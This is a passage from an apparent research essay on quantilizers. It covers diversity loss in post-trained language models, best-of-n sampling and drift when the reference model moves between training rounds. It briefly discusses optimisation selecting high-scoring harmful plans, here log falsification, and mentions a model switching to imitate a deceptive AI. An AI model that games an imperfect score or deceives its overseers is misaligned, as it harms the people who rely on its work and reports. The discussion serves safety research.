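Multiplying by c(a) and summing over a, as in the original proof, shows that the description can raise the base's expected cost by a factor of at most 1/p. A q-quantilizer over the new base can raise it by a further factor of at most 1/q, so the total factor is at most 1/(p·q). With p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, this is 1,000.

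Suppose that one manager in 10,000 falsifies logs, and that a description such as "never misses a target" fits only 100 of the 10,000, including that one. A 0.1-quantilizer keeps the ten of those 100 with the highest scores, one of whom is the fraud. The chance of selecting a fraud has then risen from 0.0001 to 0.1, the full factor of 1,000.

A description can also be harmless or even helpful. If "honest" fits the same number of managers and excludes the fraud, the expected cost falls to zero. But the bound is the same for both descriptions, so the designer has to judge which kind of people a description picks out. The original guarantee was attractive because nobody had to make such judgements.

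In a two-sentence note on a forum page dated January 2021, Carey argued that language models can be treated as quantilizers because they generate human-like text, but that their q is the probability that a human would have written the prompt, so any guarantee is very weak. For example, if a prompt has 30 tokens and each has a probability of about one in eight given the ones before it, the whole prompt has a probability of about 10⁻²⁷. The guarantee then limits expected cost only to about 10²⁷ times that of random human writing, which is too loose to be useful.

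This seems too pessimistic for the part of the prompt that describes the situation. Most of those 30 tokens might explain that there won't be enough vans tomorrow. If the company has separate evidence that people who are short of vans rarely do much harm, it can start from how those people behave, and only the words "good and extremely capable" count towards p. But the more unusual the situation, the less evidence there will be about how people behave in it.

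### Whether models vary as much as people

All of this assumes that the variation in the model's output matches real differences between people. Kang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, with versions that developers had trained further to act as assistants or to reason. The models continued conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads and chats with AI systems, and wrote eight replies to each. For three of the collections, the researchers compared the replies with what people had written, using a measure that is close to 1 when the two sets of text are indistinguishable. The pretrained models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and the assistants scored much lower.

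The assistants differed from people in how much they revealed as well as in style. In a travel-planning task, each user had a private list of wishes. In one conversation, the other side opened by asking how the user was doing. The human and the pretrained model both said they were fine, but the assistant model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating that were careful about COVID. On average, an annotating model found 0.9 wishes per message from humans, 0.9 to 1.2 from the pretrained models, and 2.8 to 6.6 from the assistants.

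These results concern what people write in conversation, but a quantilizer needs a distribution over what they would do. Kang and colleagues point out that the training text contains no direct record of actions, only what people say they have done or intend to do, and that people often don't carry out their intentions. They suggest asking a simulated person what they have just done, not what they will do. The answers might still give a misleading figure for how often managers falsify logs, since those who do have good reason not to write about it.

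Other studies measure how the spread shrinks when developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant. This post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with training on preferences or rewards. Ziaei compared models' answers with those of people in 12 countries, using 10,000 answers to World Values Survey questions. Answers from the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B had 122% of the human spread. After supervised fine-tuning, they had 59%, and accuracy had risen by less than one percentage point.

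The most accurate model in that study was the one from the temperature tests that had only half the human spread. It matched 57.9% of people's answers, compared with 52.6% for always giving each question's most common answer. For Nigeria, it kept only 11% of the spread. A designer who chose a model by its accuracy would therefore tend to get a base distribution that was too narrow, and much too narrow for some groups. The pretrained model's distribution is too wide, and its extra 22% of spread doesn't correspond to any difference between the people surveyed.

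*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines 13 versions of Olmo 3, an openly released 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. A version trained to reason on text from just two other models lost 62% of the pretrained model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning. A version with more varied training data was 38% below the pretrained model at the same stage, and lost another 23% in preference training. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the pretrained model's diversity on average.

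Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers, so the researchers measured the loss among correct answers separately. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop remained when they looked only at correct outputs, but on a programming test only 38% did. For a quantilizer, losing alternative plans that work matters more than losing plans that fail, because failing plans score low anyway.

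### Many models are not many people

If a single assistant varies too little, a designer might try pooling several from different companies, as if each were a different manager. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) shows why this may not help. Parikh gave 105 models 96 short requests, eight times each. When asked to name a tree in one word, the models answered *oak* 95% of the time. When psychologists asked people for kinds of tree, 31% said oak first.

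Parikh could compare the models' answers with people's first answers in 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. In the 14 categories with full human data, Parikh also gave each model a single vote. By that count, the models' answers were as varied as 2.2 equally common answers would be, compared with 8.9 for people. The comparison is loose because the people were American students in about 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could.

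The missing answers include ones that many people would give. *Orange* was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but it accounted for only three of 828 model answers. If the second depot's probability shrank by the same factor, it would fall from 38% to about 1%, and a quantilizer would need a much lower q to choose it as often.

Parikh found that supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect here too. A larger Olmo model gave the most common answer 23% of the time before fine-tuning and 54% after. But pretrained models already favoured these answers, ranking the most common answer first among each category's most popular candidates in 56% to 68% of categories. Fine-tuning therefore seems mainly to strengthen an existing preference.

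An earlier claim that models converge has weaker support. In a 2025 paper on the "Artificial Hivemind", 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the results reportedly formed only two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated this with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found that 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river, alongside many rarer comparisons. They also criticized the 2025 paper's measure of similarity. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas passed its threshold for convergence merely because they answered the same prompt.

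The original paper's pairs still passed two to three times as often, so Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that the convergence is an illusion. They object that nobody had compared it with human answers. Parikh's census counts exact matches and compares them with people's, which avoids both problems, at least for one-word answers.

### Asking for variety, and training for it

Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts can reliably raise the measured diversity of a model's answers, but it is less clear whether they produce useful alternatives. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but durian and rambutan together made up 78% of all answers. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), models prompted for diversity used a larger vocabulary in essay feedback and maths problems, though the kinds of feedback and problem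 changed little. Ana's email likewise has a thousand wordings that all reschedule the drivers.

Another method, verbalized sampling, is to ask the model to list several answers with a probability for each, and then draw one at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the reasoning behind it. People who rate models' answers tend to prefer familiar text, so training on their ratings teaches a model to give the most typical answer. Asking for the whole distribution might recover the less typical ones.

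*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking a model for all the answers with their probabilities did about as well as asking for the answers alone, or slightly worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers when asked for all of them and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities. For a smaller Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Coverage alone is not enough for a quantilizer, because the stated probabilities would become its base distribution γ. If the model overstated how many managers commit fraud, the quantilizer would multiply the error.

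Developers can also train a model directly on the differences between people. In *Learning to vary* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on many people's guesses at the next word of the same passage. The models' guesses then varied more like people's, and included more of the words people had guessed. But fine-tuning on human examples doesn't guarantee that a model will match how often people do something. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, 27% of the human comments on essays contained a question, compared with 41.5% of the comments from a model trained on them.

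The most ambitious attempt so far may be the language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, fine-tuned to predict human behaviour. They trained it on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Pirolli (2025) recounts in *Not Even Wrong* that it predicted people's behaviour better than every specialized model the researchers compared it with, but argues that it models behaviour without cognition and so can't explain why people choose as they do.

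This objection is relevant even though a quantilizer only needs to know how often people would take each action. Most of the decisions that anyone would want to hand over are not in the training data, so the model has to extrapolate, and it is more likely to do so correctly if it has captured the reasons for people's choices. Participants in psychology experiments also choose mainly among options that someone else has written down, so we learn little from their choices about how often a manager would think of the depot.

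### Taking the best of several samples

AI developers already use the simple approximation to a quantilizer described earlier, which keeps the highest-scoring of n samples. They call it best-of-n sampling. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives a formula for its effect when no two outputs tie. If F(a) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than a, best-of-n multiplies the probability of a by

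n · F(a)ⁿ⁻¹.

This factor is never more than n. With n = 10, it is 10 for the very best outputs, 3.9 for those at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median. A 0.1-quantilizer instead multiplies the probability of every output in the top tenth by exactly 10 and gives the rest zero probability. Best-of-ten picks an output from the top tenth about 65% of the time.

For the 1,000 managers, the two methods give almost the same result. The best of ten randomly chosen managers uses the depot 81% of the time, falsifies the log 18% of the time and reschedules the drivers less than 1% of the time. The best of 100 falsifies the log 87% of the time. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) describes the same pattern in language models. Best-of-n works very well even when n is small, but if the reward is imperfect, a larger n can select outputs that score well but are actually worse.

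Kang and colleagues used a version of this method, which they call a tandem model. A pretrained model writes several replies, and an assistant model picks one but can't change it. The chosen replies were about as close to human writing as the pretrained model's own, and nearly as varied. Selection can therefore preserve most of the variety, but the assistant was judging which reply fitted the conversation. Selecting by a score such as the number of parcels delivered would favour one kind of behaviour much more strongly.

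Since best-of-n needs n samples for every decision, developers have tried training a model to produce the selected outputs directly. *BOND* (2024) works out the exact best-of-n distribution, including cases where the same output can come up twice, and trains a model to match it. A commenter on the 2022 post similarly suggested training a student model on filtered data, which is roughly what Carey did with recorded games.

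Such methods don't settle how to train a true quantilizer. The participant on Forethought's newsletter called this an open problem in a discussion of making AI systems risk-averse. A trained model can match its target closely on average and still give a rare, harmful action more probability than the cap allows, and best-of-n can't supply training examples when good actions are extremely rare.

### When the reference point moves

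Developers who train a model in several rounds also have to decide what to compare it with. Suppose that in each round they maximize the expected score minus a penalty for KL divergence,

E[U] − β · KL(P‖γ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best distribution is then proportional to γ(a)·exp(U(a)/β). If γ stays the same, repeating the training changes nothing. But if each round uses the previous round's result as its new reference, the exponents add up, and after m rounds the distribution is proportional to γ(a)·exp(m·U(a)/β). This is what one round would have produced with a penalty m times weaker.

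The table starts from the 1,000 managers. Plan A scores 40 parcels, plan B scores 50 and plan C scores 60, and β is 10 parcels.

| Rounds | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the managers) | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 1 | 34% | 58% | 8% |
| 2 | 13% | 62% | 24% |
| 3 | 4% | 47% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 11% | 89% |

No round moves the system more than 0.2 nats from the previous one, so each step looks harmless on its own. After five rounds, the system is 3.2 nats from the managers, more than three times the sum of the steps. Repeated quantilizing causes the same drift, but faster. A 0.1-quantilizer over the output of another 0.1-quantilizer keeps only the top 1% of the original managers, all of whom falsify the log. Developers can avoid this by always measuring divergence from the original model, but some don't penalize it at all. The reinforcement learning stage that Karouzos and colleagues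 studied in Olmo 3 had no KL penalty.

Another commenter on the 2022 post proposed deliberately moving the reference. A developer could repeatedly ask the model for the work of a pretty good biologist and train it on the outputs, so that its standard for pretty good work rises over time. The commenter wasn't sure this would be safer than asking for a superhuman biologist directly. The post's author thought gradual improvement might at least avoid a sudden switch to imitating a deceptive AI, but found it plausible that a continuous path leads from a median human to a very dangerous model.
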